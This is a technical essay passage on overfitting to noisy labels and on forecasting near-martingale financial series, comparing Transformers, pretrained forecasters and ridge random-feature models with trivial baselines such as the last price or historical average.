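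Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) complicate this advice to stop early. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, they trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars, but larger, deeper networks did not. The larger networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every car's random label, and further training did little harm.

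The test images were all cats and dogs, so the main experiment did not measure errors on the kind of image that had random labels. However, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová saw similar behaviour when they gave the random labels to cats and dogs instead. The difference from the SVHN result may have more to do with the task, since cats and dogs are harder to tell apart than zeros and ones. With a few thousand images, longer training may still improve the useful part of the model enough to outweigh the harm from the noise, whereas it brings no such improvement when the target is constant.

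### What a fluctuation costs

Both image experiments counted classification errors, which don't capture much of the variance that squared loss measures. Suppose the correct label is always +1 and noise flips each training label with probability p. The average label is then 1 − 2p, and the noise variance σ² is 4p(1 − p). Variance in the fitted function affects classification only when it pushes the function below zero, whereas squared loss includes all of it.

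The table applies both measures to the same model, whose predictions vary around the average label with variance σ²/4. The error rates are calculated assuming this variation is Gaussian.

| Share of labels flipped | Average label | Excess risk, squared loss | Wrong class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.25σ² | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.25σ² | 7% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.25σ² | 19% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.25σ² | 34% |

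The variance causes almost no errors when few labels are flipped, because the average label is far from zero. The same relative variance causes many errors when the labels are nearly coin flips, as with the direction of the next price change.

The threshold protects models less when they follow individual labels. If straight segments join neighbouring points on a line, a segment between two flipped labels is wrong throughout, and a segment between a flipped and an unflipped label is wrong for half its length. The error rate is therefore p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as for the nearest-neighbour rule, although the segments have two thirds of that rule's excess risk under squared loss.

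Classification also ignores the scale of the predictions, since halving all of them changes no class. This matters in the theory that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová offer for their experiment. In their model, a share 1 − ε of the labels follows a linear rule, equal to the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, and the rest are coin flips. They train a kernel model by gradient descent and let the number of inputs d grow in proportion to n. In that limit the kernel matrix behaves like

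C + bI,

where C contains the inner products of the training inputs divided by d, and b is the strength of the kernel's higher-order terms relative to its linear term. As in the high-dimensional kernel bound of the previous section, the higher-order terms act like a ridge penalty, here of size b, even though the model interpolates.

If b is small, the test error reaches its minimum before interpolation, so early stopping helps. If b is large, the error falls until the end of training, but a kernel with a smaller b would do better. At the boundary between the two cases, full interpolation gives the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. The formulas in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* imply that the boundary is at

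b = (1 − a²)/a², with a = (1 − ε)√(2/π).

Here a² is the share of the label variance that a linear function of the inputs can explain, so the boundary is a noise-to-signal ratio. It rises from about 1.5 when 20% of the labels are random to 156 when 90% are and 15,700 when 99% are. For any given kernel, early stopping becomes necessary once the noise is high enough.

When every label is random, the regression function is zero, so the excess risk under squared loss is the average squared prediction. According to the same formulas, this risk rises throughout training if the model starts at zero, and it is therefore best not to train at all, whatever the value of b. How high the risk ends up still depends on b. With as many inputs as observations, the excess risk at interpolation is 1.14σ² for b = 0.1, 0.17σ² for b = 1 and 0.007σ² for b = 10.

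### Spikes in one dimension

For networks with a single input, whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic can depend on the loss used to measure test error. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2024) proves this for two-layer networks of any width, plus a straight line whose coefficients carry no penalty, choosing the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit every label. Overfitting is tempered with probability approaching one under absolute loss, the average size of the error, but catastrophic under squared loss, even if the regression function is zero and the noise is Gaussian.

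The fitted function consists of straight pieces, but these don't always run from one point to the next. Every bend adds to the norm of the weights, so training favours fewer bends. If straight segments joining four neighbouring points would bend downwards at both middle points, the network can instead extend the first and last segments until they meet between the middle points, which replaces two bends with one. The extended segments meet above both middle labels and form a spike. Joining the points cannot produce such a spike, because each segment stays between the labels at its two ends.

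Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the three gaps between the four inputs. The outer segments have slopes of about σ/ℓ₁ and σ/ℓ₃, and the spike rises along the less steep of the two. Its height is therefore about

σℓ₂/max(ℓ₁, ℓ₃).

A very tall spike occurs only when two pairs of inputs are both unusually close. If the inputs are random and the average gap is one, the chance that both outer gaps are below a small number u is about u². The average of (height)^q then includes the integral of 2u × u^(−q) near u = 0, which is finite for q below 2 and first becomes infinite at q = 2. Absolute loss corresponds to q = 1 and squared loss to q = 2, so the average squared error is infinite.

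The failure may be hard to notice in a finite sample. Among n points, the smallest value of max(ℓ₁, ℓ₃) is typically about 1/√n of the average gap. Cutting off the integral at this value suggests that the squared error grows only like log n.

Joshi and colleagues find two further complications:

- Even the absolute error has an infinite average over training samples. Beyond the first and last inputs, the network extends the outermost segment, which is extremely steep in the rare samples where two end points nearly coincide.
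- If the inputs are evenly spaced, overfitting is tempered under both losses, because a spike can be at most about twice as high as the function would be without it.

The theorem describes the network with the smallest weights, and nobody has proved that ordinary training finds it in regression. Joshi and colleagues justify the choice by noting that a small penalty on the weights favours such networks and by citing earlier experiments in which gradient descent produced similar spikes. The height of a spike matters little in classification, and they cite a parallel analysis by Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir that found tempered overfitting for classifiers of this kind.

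### Networks that overfit benignly

Other theorems show that networks can fit noisy labels and still classify almost optimally. According to Joshi and colleagues, these results assume that the input dimension grows with the sample size and that a linear classifier could also fit every training label. Under these assumptions, the networks behave much like linear models and, as in the very wide ones discussed earlier, noise in a training label barely affects predictions on new inputs. Mallinar and colleagues object that in practice the dimension is fixed while the sample grows.

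Park and colleagues obtain benign overfitting under squared loss in a fixed dimension by changing how training starts. Their two-layer ReLU network takes inputs on a sphere and has two kinds of hidden unit. A small share of the units have ordinary random weights and respond over large regions. Each of the others initially responds only on a tiny cap of the sphere, and the caps are smaller for larger samples. Setting the caps requires knowing the sample size but not seeing the data.

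When no two training inputs are very close, each small unit responds to at most one of them. The fitted function of the corresponding kernel model then splits exactly into two parts. The first approaches ridge regression, which estimates the regression function. The second consists of narrow spikes that fit whatever ridge regression leaves over. If the spikes have radius at most a in d dimensions, their average squared size at a new input is at most

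na^(d−1).

In five dimensions with 1,000 observations, one of the paper's settings gives the small caps a radius of about 0.0034. For labels between −1 and 1, the spikes then add at most 0.000002 to the average squared prediction. Park and colleagues prove that a wide enough network stays close to this kernel model throughout training, so its excess risk goes to zero even though it eventually fits every label.

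This gradient-trained network thus ends up close to the lookup table of the earlier sections, with ridge regression in place of the mean. The guarantee requires a width polynomial in n and a training time that grows roughly like n³. For a constant target, the proven bound on the excess risk falls like 1/√n, whereas the sample mean's excess risk falls like 1/n. With a standard initialisation, most hidden units respond over large regions, and nothing confines the noise in this way.

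### Random interpolating networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, ask how well a network would predict if training were equally likely to produce any of the weight settings that fit the data. They fix a width W, a depth D and a limit on the size of the weights, then choose uniformly at random from all weight settings that match every training label within a tolerance τ. They measure the probability that the chosen network's prediction at a new input differs from the true value by more than τ.

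Such a network can predict well because many weight settings compute simple functions. A large network can compute the same function as a small one by keeping its extra units switched off, and most of the weights attached to those units can then take any value. If the true function needs only a small network, the settings that reproduce it can take up far more volume than the settings that fit the sample but predict badly.

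Corrupted labels make the simplest solution larger, because it needs extra units to produce a spike at each corrupted point. Madhow and Wang show that if an adversary changes a share ε of the labels by a bounded amount, and the depth grows in proportion to the sample size, the probability of a miss is at most of order Wε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the small network. They compare this level to tempered overfitting and call it a risk floor.

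However, the result is only an upper bound, so the true error could be much lower. It also holds at a particular sample size, and as n grows with ε fixed, the bound eventually grows like log n. It is informative only when the noise is rare. With a width of 50 and 1% of labels corrupted, Wε is already 0.5, and the quantity it bounds is a probability, which can't exceed one. Gaussian noise changes every label, so ε is one and the bound doesn't constrain the error in the constant-target experiment.

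### Averaging over random seeds

When experimenters cannot calculate a network's variance, they can estimate part of it by training the network several times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. Under squared loss, the average error of the separate networks exceeds the error of their averaged prediction by exactly the average squared distance between each network's prediction and the averaged one. The improvement from averaging therefore measures how much the predictions vary between runs.

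*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (Richman, 2026) makes this comparison on motor insurance data. The target was the number of claims on a policy, which is mostly unpredictable. Richman trained each model with five random seeds on samples of about 200,000 to four million rows. The simplest model was a generalised linear model, in which the logarithm of the expected number of claims is a weighted sum of the policy's characteristics. The others included several Transformers, which are neural networks that learn which characteristics to consider together.

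Averaging the predictions from the five seeds reduced Poisson deviance, a measure of misfit for counts, by 0.001003 for a basic Transformer and 0.000018 for the generalised linear model, averaged over the sample sizes. The Transformer's improvement was more than 50 times as large. As with squared loss, the averaged prediction cannot have a higher deviance than the separate models have on average. When the seeds disagree only slightly, the improvement is roughly the variance between their predictions divided by the predicted number of claims.

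The ratio probably overstates the difference in total variance. All five runs used the same training rows, so they do not show how predictions would change with a new sample. A generalised linear model has essentially one best fit to a given sample, so every seed should lead close to it. Its coefficients still vary from sample to sample, but seed averaging does not measure this.

With about four million training rows, the flexible models also predicted better. The table gives the Poisson deviance for some of them, where lower is better. TabM and TabM-mini are networks that average the predictions of many slightly different versions of one model, which share most of their weights.

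| Model | Training data, average of five seeds | Test data, single seed | Test data, average of five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 0.29018 | 0.29201 | 0.29200 |
| Basic Transformer | 0.28792 | 0.29138 | 0.29085 |
| TabM | 0.28000 | 0.29003 | 0.28984 |
| Largest TabM-mini | 0.26182 | 0.28936 | 0.28885 |

The largest TabM-mini had about 32 million parameters, compared with about 600 for the generalised linear model. Its deviance was 0.027 higher on test data than on training data, which was about 15 times the linear model's gap. It still predicted best, because claims depend on combinations of characteristics that the linear model left out, and with enough rows, the benefit of learning those combinations outweighed the extra variance. The improvement was only 1.1% of the deviance.

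With about 200,000 rows, an ordinary feed-forward network did worse than the linear model even after averaging over seeds, scoring 0.29424 against 0.29343. The averaged Transformer scored 0.29340, better than the linear model by 0.00003. Averaging typically gains far more than that, so a Transformer trained once would probably have done worse than the linear model.

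## A Transformer and a one-parameter line on EUR/USD prices

In the insurance data, flexible models predicted best once they had enough rows, because a policy's characteristics carry some information about claims. Past exchange rates carry far less information about future ones. Andreoletti compared a Transformer with the one-parameter line on the price of the euro in dollars (EUR/USD).

### The best forecast of a martingale

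Write Xₜ for the price at time t. The martingale condition from the first section is then

E(Xₜ₊₁ | everything known at t) = Xₜ.

By the same rule, the expected value of Xₜ₊₂ given what is known at t + 1 is Xₜ₊₁. At time t, the expected value of Xₜ₊₁ is Xₜ, so the expected value of Xₜ₊₂ is also Xₜ, and repeating the argument covers every horizon. The last price is therefore the best forecast at every horizon, and zero is the best forecast of every return. A model given only a recent window is at no disadvantage, because the window contains Xₜ.

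This condition restricts only the average of the next change. Suppose each change is a coin flip, +1 or −1, multiplied by a size that depends on recent trading. The change always averages zero, but its square is predictable. Real markets behave much like this, with calm and volatile periods that persist, so volatility can be worth forecasting even when the direction of the price is not.

Large models have no clear advantage in forecasting volatility either. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine pretrained networks with eight econometric models on the volatility of 50 stocks, currencies and futures. As a group, the networks did not do better than the econometric models. Only the smallest network had a lower average loss than a standard regression on past volatility at every horizon, and the margin was narrow.

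A martingale with a finite variance also cannot be stationary, meaning that its distribution is the same at every date, unless it never moves. Its next change is uncorrelated with its current value, so

Var(Xₜ₊₁) = Var(Xₜ) + Var(Xₜ₊₁ − Xₜ).

Stationarity makes the first two variances equal, so the variance of the change must be zero. Andreoletti's comparison of the line with the nearest-neighbour rule assumes that the training and test windows come from one distribution and that the test window is independent of the rest. Many separate price paths, each with its own random starting price, would fit that description, but a single exchange-rate series fits it less well. If the rate has a stable long-run distribution, it must tend to drift back after large moves, so the last price is not exactly the best forecast, although the difference is tiny over a few minutes.

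### The experiment

Andreoletti used prices at 30-second intervals from the end of December 2020 to July 2025. Each of 1,159 trading days supplies one window. The input is the 451 prices from 13:00 to 16:45 UTC, and the target is the next 30 prices. Andreoletti used the first 811 windows for training, the next tenth for validation and the last 233 or so for testing.

The flexible model was PatchTST, introduced in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022). It cuts a series into short patches of consecutive values and processes each patch as a language model processes a word. Andreoletti describes the model as moderately sized and standard but does not give its dimensions. The default version has three layers, whose dimensions imply about 400,000 weights, while 811 windows of 30 prices contain only 24,330 target values. The other model was the one-coefficient line described earlier.

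PatchTST's average squared error was 1.71 times the line's, and it did worse than the line on about 92% of the test windows. The slope bound from the nearest-neighbour section implies that, with 811 windows, the line's excess risk is well below 1% of σ², so the line is practically the last-value forecast. If the price is a martingale, PatchTST's excess risk was therefore about 0.7σ². The nearest-neighbour rule would have had an excess risk of at least σ².

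The size of the result is less certain than its direction, because Andreoletti also describes the error as "nearly three times larger" and the share of windows as 94%. The paper also says the target runs from 16:45 to 18:00, but 30 half-minute steps last only 15 minutes. The final timestamp in the dataset, 16:59:30, suggests that the targets end at about 17:00. The economics index IDEAS links only to the first version of the paper and lists no correction.

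The 1.71 and the 92% together suggest that PatchTST's forecasts are jagged, or that they stray from the last price about as far on quiet days as on volatile ones. Suppose that the price is a random walk with constant volatility, and that PatchTST's forecast differs from the last price by the same amount at all 30 steps. Such a forecast wins whenever the price moves far enough in its direction, so PatchTST would lose on only 65% to 70% of the windows even if the difference were large enough to raise the average error by 71%. If the difference instead varied independently from step to step, the forecast would rarely match the price by luck, and PatchTST would lose on nearly all the windows.

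### Bias, variance and the missing test

Andreoletti attributes the extra error to variance from reused noise, but the experiment does not test this explanation. Without a reported training error, we can't tell whether PatchTST interpolated. Its default version uses dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and makes memorising harder. Researchers also often use a validation set to stop training early.

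Some of the extra error could be bias. PatchTST had to predict price levels, and a network that smooths over the most recent prices will not reproduce the last price, whichever windows it trains on. A jagged forecast can also be biased if every training sample leads to the same jagged pattern.

The cause could also lie in the architecture. *Curse of Attention* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor forecasts of Transformers to how attention, their central component, learns when successive steps have different signs. The EUR/USD result covers only one currency pair and one reported architecture, so it is also compatible with that explanation. Testing a flexible network without attention would help distinguish between the two explanations.

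An experimenter could separate bias from variance by repeatedly drawing 811 windows with replacement from the training set and fitting PatchTST to each sample. For a martingale, the squared distance between the average forecast and the last price would estimate the squared bias. The spread of the forecasts around their average, which Richman's insurance study measured across random seeds, would estimate the variance. If Andreoletti is right, the variance should make up most of the 0.7σ². A training error far below σ² would also show that the network had memorised noise.

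Resampling only approximates this, because each resampled set contains about 63% of the distinct windows and all the sets share the same 811 days. A cleaner version would keep the size of every 30-second change and randomize its sign. The resulting price is an exact martingale with realistic volatility, and each new set of signs gives a new training sample.

Such tests are uncommon. *Unveiling the limitations of transformer models in time series forecasting* argues more generally that comparisons of Transformers rarely account for the uncertainty from training.

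### The last value on a standard benchmark

The comparison with trivial forecasts goes back to *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which tested five Transformers on nine datasets, including the daily exchange rates of eight countries. The baselines were one-layer linear models and a forecast that repeats the last value. The table gives mean squared errors on the exchange rates, in normalised units. DLinear splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and fits a linear layer to each. FEDformer was the best of the Transformers on these data, and Informer was an earlier design.

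| Forecast | 96 days | 192 days | 336 days | 720 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.305 | 0.823 |
| DLinear | 0.081 | 0.157 | 0.305 | 0.643 |
| One linear layer | 0.082 | 0.167 | 0.328 | 0.964 |
| FEDformer | 0.148 | 0.271 | 0.460 | 1.195 |
| Informer | 0.847 | 1.204 | 1.672 | 2.478 |

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Transformers may have overfitted to sudden changes in the training data. The ranking reversed on electricity use, which has strong daily cycles. Repeating the last value had an error of 1.588 at the shortest horizon, compared with 0.193 for FEDformer.

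A linear model can also do worse than repeating the last value, as a linear layer with about 242,000 coefficients did when predicting 720 future values from 336 past ones. DLinear did better than the last value at that horizon, but this is weak evidence that the exchange rate is predictable, since the dataset's 7,588 days contain only ten non-overlapping stretches of 720 days.

FEDformer's error was 83% above that of repeating the last value at a horizon of 96 days, but only 45% above it at 720 days. If the excess came only from copied label noise, the ratio should stay roughly constant, because the noise in the labels also grows with the horizon. The falling ratio suggests that part of the error comes from something that grows more slowly, such as a failure to reproduce the last price. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026), no machine-learning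 model predicted the price level better than the last value, but the gap also narrowed at longer horizons.

PatchTST's error was much closer to that of the last-value forecast on the daily rates than on the half-minute prices. *xPatch* (2024) reports an error of 0.317 for PatchTST at 336 days, 4% above the last-value error that Zeng and colleagues report. The 71% gap on EUR/USD is therefore not a fixed property of the architecture. An error of a given size is much larger relative to the typical price move over 15 minutes than over 336 days.

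*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, the paper that introduced PatchTST, left the exchange rates out of its benchmark. It explained that in an efficient market the best prediction is the previous value, and that repeating this value had matched or beaten the best published results.

### Pretrained forecasters

Since then, much of the field has moved to time-series foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many unrelated series. Forecasters often use them "zero-shot", without any training on the series of interest, so the models cannot memorise noise in training labels from that series. Noise in the window of past values they receive as input can still affect their forecasts.

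Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested five such models on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 index futures, and fixed the analysis plan before opening the test data. The models received the last 400 one-minute prices, or transformed versions of them, and predicted the return over the next five minutes to two hours. None of the 160 combinations of model, input type, horizon and market had a lower mean absolute error than a forecast of no change. With ordinary prices as input, the errors were 2% to 15% higher than that forecast's. For Gaussian errors, a 15% increase in absolute error corresponds to about a 31% increase in squared error, so even the largest increase here was smaller than PatchTST's on EUR/USD.

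In a placebo test, Upadhyay gave every one-minute return a random sign, which removes any predictable direction. The models still forecast moves of about the same size as on the real data. The correlation between predicted and actual prices, a common measure of forecast quality, was above 0.9996 for every model. Nearly all of that correlation comes from knowing the current price, and a forecast of no change scored even higher.

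Training on the target series did not bring the error below that of a no-change forecast. Kronos, a network pretrained on more than 12 billion records of market prices, had 1.72 times the absolute error of that forecast on the Nasdaq futures. Fine-tuning a small version on those futures raised the ratio to 1.99, while training the architecture on them from scratch gave 1.10.

The test could have missed a weak signal. To check, Upadhyay planted a signal by making each return repeat the sign of the previous return with a chosen probability. When that probability was below about 60%, even a forecaster who knew the rule rarely passed the test. At 80%, the pretrained models recovered roughly a third to half of the possible improvement at five minutes. Upadhyay also tested two of them on the 30-minute version, and both did worse than a forecast of no change.

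Upadhyay cites a 2026 comparison by Konat and Sarwas in which four pretrained models did not outperform the random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments.

Other results favour the large models somewhat more. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) compared zero-shot models with networks trained separately on each of five US stocks. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), the pretrained models came first in eight of the ten tasks. But their improvements over a random walk were small, and statistically significant for only two pairs of model and stock, so the trivial forecast was harder to beat than the networks trained on the noisy series.

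### How large a forecast should be

If returns are nearly unpredictable, a good forecast of them should be nearly flat. Let the forecast and the target both average zero, let r be their correlation, and let a be the standard deviation of the forecast divided by that of the target. The forecast's squared error, relative to that of always predicting zero, is then

1 − 2ar + a².

The squared error is smallest at a = r, and the forecast beats predicting zero only if a is below 2r. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, the best possible correlation is about 0.1, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would vary only a tenth as much as the returns. Forecasts from the small version of Kronos varied about 1.5 times as much as the actual returns and were almost uncorrelated with them, so the formula gives a squared error more than three times that of predicting zero.

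Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, prove the a = r result and use it to explain why pretrained models' forecasts of hourly returns on 1,000 US stocks were almost flat and also ranked the stocks poorly. The problem largely disappeared when the models forecast the same stocks' trading volume, which is easier to predict. When they instead trained networks to maximise the correlation across stocks, the rankings improved, but the forecasts could become more than 20 times as variable as the returns. They cite Andreoletti for low-amplitude forecasts of returns, but the EUR/USD experiment used prices, and PatchTST's forecasts there were too far from flat.

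The poor rankings are a separate failure. Squared error summed over individual stocks does not directly reward a model for ordering them correctly, and two sets of forecasts can have the same squared error but very different rankings.

A Transformer can find weak signals that a linear model misses. Garcia and Remy (2026), in *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, generated 2,500 training days for ten series, so that they knew the best possible predictor, and measured how closely each model's forecasts correlated with it. The comparison model was the Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. At a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.01, the results depended on the form of the signal:

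- For a linear signal, the Lasso reached a correlation of 0.785 with the best predictor, and the Transformer 0.212.
- When features of one series predicted a different series, the Transformer was slightly ahead, at 0.118 against 0.099.
- When the effect of one feature depended on the sign of another, only the Transformer found the signal.

Correlation does not depend on the size of the forecasts, so these results do not show that the Transformer would beat a constant forecast of zero under squared loss. In the linear case, its correlation with the noisy target would be only about 0.02, so by the formula above, it would beat zero only if its forecasts varied less than about 4% as much as the target.

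Size and ranking also diverge in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025), which covers daily stock returns in excess of the risk-free rate. The table gives out-of-sample R² for US stocks. CatBoost is an ensemble of decision trees, and Chronos is a pretrained Transformer.

| Model | 5 past days as input | 512 past days as input |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, zero-shot | −46.86% | −1.37% |
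| Chronos, fine-tuned | −17.02% | −1.89% |
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% |

CatBoost is also flexible, but its R² was close to zero. Zero-shot Chronos did far worse with five past days than with 512. Fine-tuning removed much of that shortfall but made the 512-day result slightly worse.

Rahimikia and colleagues also trained foundation models from scratch on financial data and used their forecasts to choose stocks to buy and to bet against. One version of TimesFM, trained on stock returns and company characteristics from around the world, had a Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its volatility) of 7.62 before trading costs, compared with 6.39 for CatBoost. Such a portfolio depends on the ranking of the stocks, which stays the same if every forecast is ten times too large. It also requires daily trading, and at the highest trading cost they considered, 0.4%, every model in their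 cost comparison had a negative Sharpe ratio.

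## Twelve thousand random features and the US equity premium

The equity premium is the stock market's return minus the risk-free interest rate. Economists have long tried to predict it from month to month. In 2008 Goyal and Welch found that most standard predictors did little to forecast it on new data. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued that the earlier models were too small. The *Journal of Finance* published their paper in 2024, and economists have since debated whether a model with a thousand times more features than observations can time the market.

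### Fifteen predictors and twelve months of returns

Kelly and colleagues predicted the monthly return on an index of US stocks, using data from 1926 to 2020. Their inputs were the previous month's return and 14 variables that Goyal and Welch collected, such as the dividend yield, inflation and the Treasury bill rate. They divided each return by the standard deviation of returns over the preceding 12 months, so that calm and volatile periods counted about equally.

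They then expanded the 15 predictors into random Fourier features. For each pair of features, they drew 15 random weights, computed the weighted sum of the predictors, and took the sine and cosine of twice that sum. Repeating this 6,000 times gave 12,000 features. The features contain no information beyond the 15 predictors, but a linear model with enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function of those predictors.

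Each month, they fitted a ridge regression to the latest 12 months and forecast the next one. They varied the number of features from 2 to 12,000, which took the feature ratio γ up to 1,000, and the ridge penalty λ from 0.001 to 1,000. They repeated everything with 1,000 sets of random weights and also tried training windows of 60 and 120 months.

They judged the forecasts by simulating a trading strategy that invests in the market in proportion to the forecast and bets against it when the forecast is negative. Their main measure was the strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average profit divided by its volatility. Multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 gives the annual figure.

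The Sharpe ratio rose with the number of features, apart from a dip near γ = 1, where least squares is least stable. With 12,000 features and λ = 1,000, the annualized Sharpe ratio was 0.47. The strategy also reduced its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. Kelly and colleagues called the improvement with more features the "virtue of complexity". *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows the same protocol, interprets their results as showing no further benefit beyond about 50 features per observation.

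Kelly and colleagues also prove that, with the best penalty, both R² and the Sharpe ratio rise strictly as a model includes more of the true features. In their setting, the expected return depends on a great many features that each contribute a little, and a small model misses most of them. If the total signal is zero, a larger model has nothing more to capture. The theorem assumes that the signal is greater than zero, so it cannot be used to determine whether these 15 predictors contain any.

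### Trading profit with a negative R²

In the same tests, a linear model with the 15 original predictors and λ = 1,000 had an out-of-sample R² of −3.8% but a Sharpe ratio of 0.46. The random-feature model had an R² of 0.6% and almost the same Sharpe ratio. Kelly and colleagues measured R² against a forecast of zero.

To see how a forecast can lose to zero and still make money, write f for the forecast and R for the return. Expanding the squared error shows that the R² against a forecast of zero is

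(2E(fR) − E(f²)) / E(R²).

Since f is also the size of the position, E(fR) is the average trading profit. The strategy makes money if E(fR) is positive, but R² is positive only if E(fR) exceeds half the average squared position. Large positions can therefore lower R² even when they are profitable.

The table illustrates this for an asset whose expected return varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Here σ² = 1 and all variation is Gaussian.

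| Forecast | R² against zero | Average monthly profit | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true expected return | 1% | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Five times the true expected return | −15% | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| The true expected return plus unrelated noise with standard deviation 0.5 | −24% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Making every forecast five times too large sharply lowers R² but leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, because profit and risk grow by the same factor. Adding noise unrelated to returns lowers both measures, so judging a model by its Sharpe ratio still penalizes variance even though it ignores errors in the forecasts' overall scale.

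A strategy can also have a positive Sharpe ratio without any forecasting skill if the market tends to rise. A forecaster who always predicts the same positive return holds a fixed amount of the market and gets the market's Sharpe ratio. Researchers therefore calculate alpha, the part of a strategy's average profit that its exposure to the market does not explain. Kelly and colleagues found that the random-feature strategy's alpha had a t-statistic of 2.9, and values above about 2 conventionally count as significant.

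### The best penalty when every slope is zero

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that none of the features predicts returns. Its model has an intercept, which the penalty does not shrink, and a slope for each feature. Under this assumption, every true slope is zero, so the target is a constant plus noise.

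They prove that the best penalty is then infinite. This leaves only the mean of the training returns as the forecast, which finance researchers call the historical average. As the numbers of features and observations grow in proportion, the forecast's expected squared error approaches σ². For isotropic features, the infinite penalty follows from Dobriban and Wager's formula for λ*. Guo and colleagues extend the result to correlated features.

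Their account of the unpenalised model contains a misprint. For γ above one, they give the bias as r² multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), whereas Hastie and colleagues give the factor as (γ − 1)/γ. The printed factor exceeds one, which would make the model worse than a forecast of zero even without label noise. The misprint does not affect the theorem, because r² is zero there.

Guo and colleagues argue that the number of features is a poor measure of a penalised model's complexity. They use the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values follow the training labels:

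EDF = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yₜ, ŷₜ),

where ŷₜ is the fitted value for the label yₜ. This is the covariance from the first section, added up over the training sample and divided by σ². For ordinary least squares it equals the number of coefficients. For ridge regression with an intercept it is

EDF = 1 + Σ dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ),

where the dⱼ are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix of the features. As λ grows, the EDF falls to one, the value for a historical average. Guo and colleagues write that it rises to the number of features plus one as λ goes to zero, but this holds only when there are fewer features than observations. A model that reproduces 12 returns exactly has an EDF of 12, however many features it uses.

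The formula also gives an upper bound on the complexity of the model that Kelly and colleagues favoured. Guo and colleagues scale each feature to have a variance of one within the training window, so the eigenvalues add up to about 12,000, and at most 11 are positive. With λ = 1,000, the EDF is then at most about 6.7. The model with 12,000 features therefore fits the returns no more closely than a regression with six or seven coefficients.

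### Ninety years of forecasts

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with an intercept, averaging the results over 100 sets of random features. They measured R² against the average of the same 12 training months. The table covers 1931 to 2020, and its last column gives the t-statistic for profit that neither the market nor a strategy based on the historical average explains.

| Forecast | R² against 12-month average | Annual Sharpe ratio | Correlation with historical-average strategy | t-statistic for remaining profit |
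|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 0 | 0.43 | 1 | – |
| 12,000 features, λ = 10⁹ | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 12,000 features, λ = 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| 12,000 features, cross-validated penalty | −0.01 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | −0.01 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Holding the market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, higher than that of any of these strategies. Without a penalty, R² was −0.02 before 1975 and −0.01 afterwards.

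The unpenalised model reproduced all 12 training returns exactly, yet its squared error was only about 1% higher than the historical average's. For isotropic features, the formula σ²n/(p − n − 1) gives an even smaller increase, about 0.1% of σ². The difference probably arises because all 12,000 features depend on the same 15 predictors, many of which change slowly. Some training months therefore resemble the month being forecast, and the noise in their returns affects the forecast.

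The 12-month historical average is a weak benchmark, however. If returns are independent with a constant mean c, its excess risk is σ²/12, or 8.3% of σ². Guo and colleagues report that the standardised returns have a mean of 0.16 with a t-statistic of 5. Over about 1,090 months, this implies that c², the excess risk of always predicting zero, is about 2.3% of σ². Measured against a forecast of zero, the 12-month average would therefore have an R² of about −6%, and a 120-month average about +1.4%. The two papers' R² values use different benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly.

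Actual returns do not fit these assumptions perfectly. Before 1975, the strategy based on the 12-month average had a higher Sharpe ratio than the market, 0.52 against 0.46, and a significant alpha. After 1975, its Sharpe ratio was 0.35, against 0.56 for the market, and the alpha was no longer significant. Most of the random-feature model's apparent success follows the same pattern.

#### Cross-validation with one month

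A forecaster has to choose the penalty without knowing future returns. Guo and colleagues fitted the model to the first 11 months of each window, tested a range of penalties on the twelfth month, and kept the one with the smallest error. They selected the largest penalty allowed, 10⁹, in 47.68% of months, and the median EDF was 2.49. They interpret how often the largest penalty was selected as support for zero slopes.

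That evidence is weak because each choice of penalty rests on a single month's return. The forecasts under different penalties differ little compared with the noise in one month's return, so the actual return usually falls above or below all of them, and the historical average is closest about half the time. A rate near 50% is therefore roughly what chance would produce. The paper's cross-validation theorem does not justify the procedure either, because it applies to leave-one-out cross-validation in a large sample.

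#### Randomised predictors

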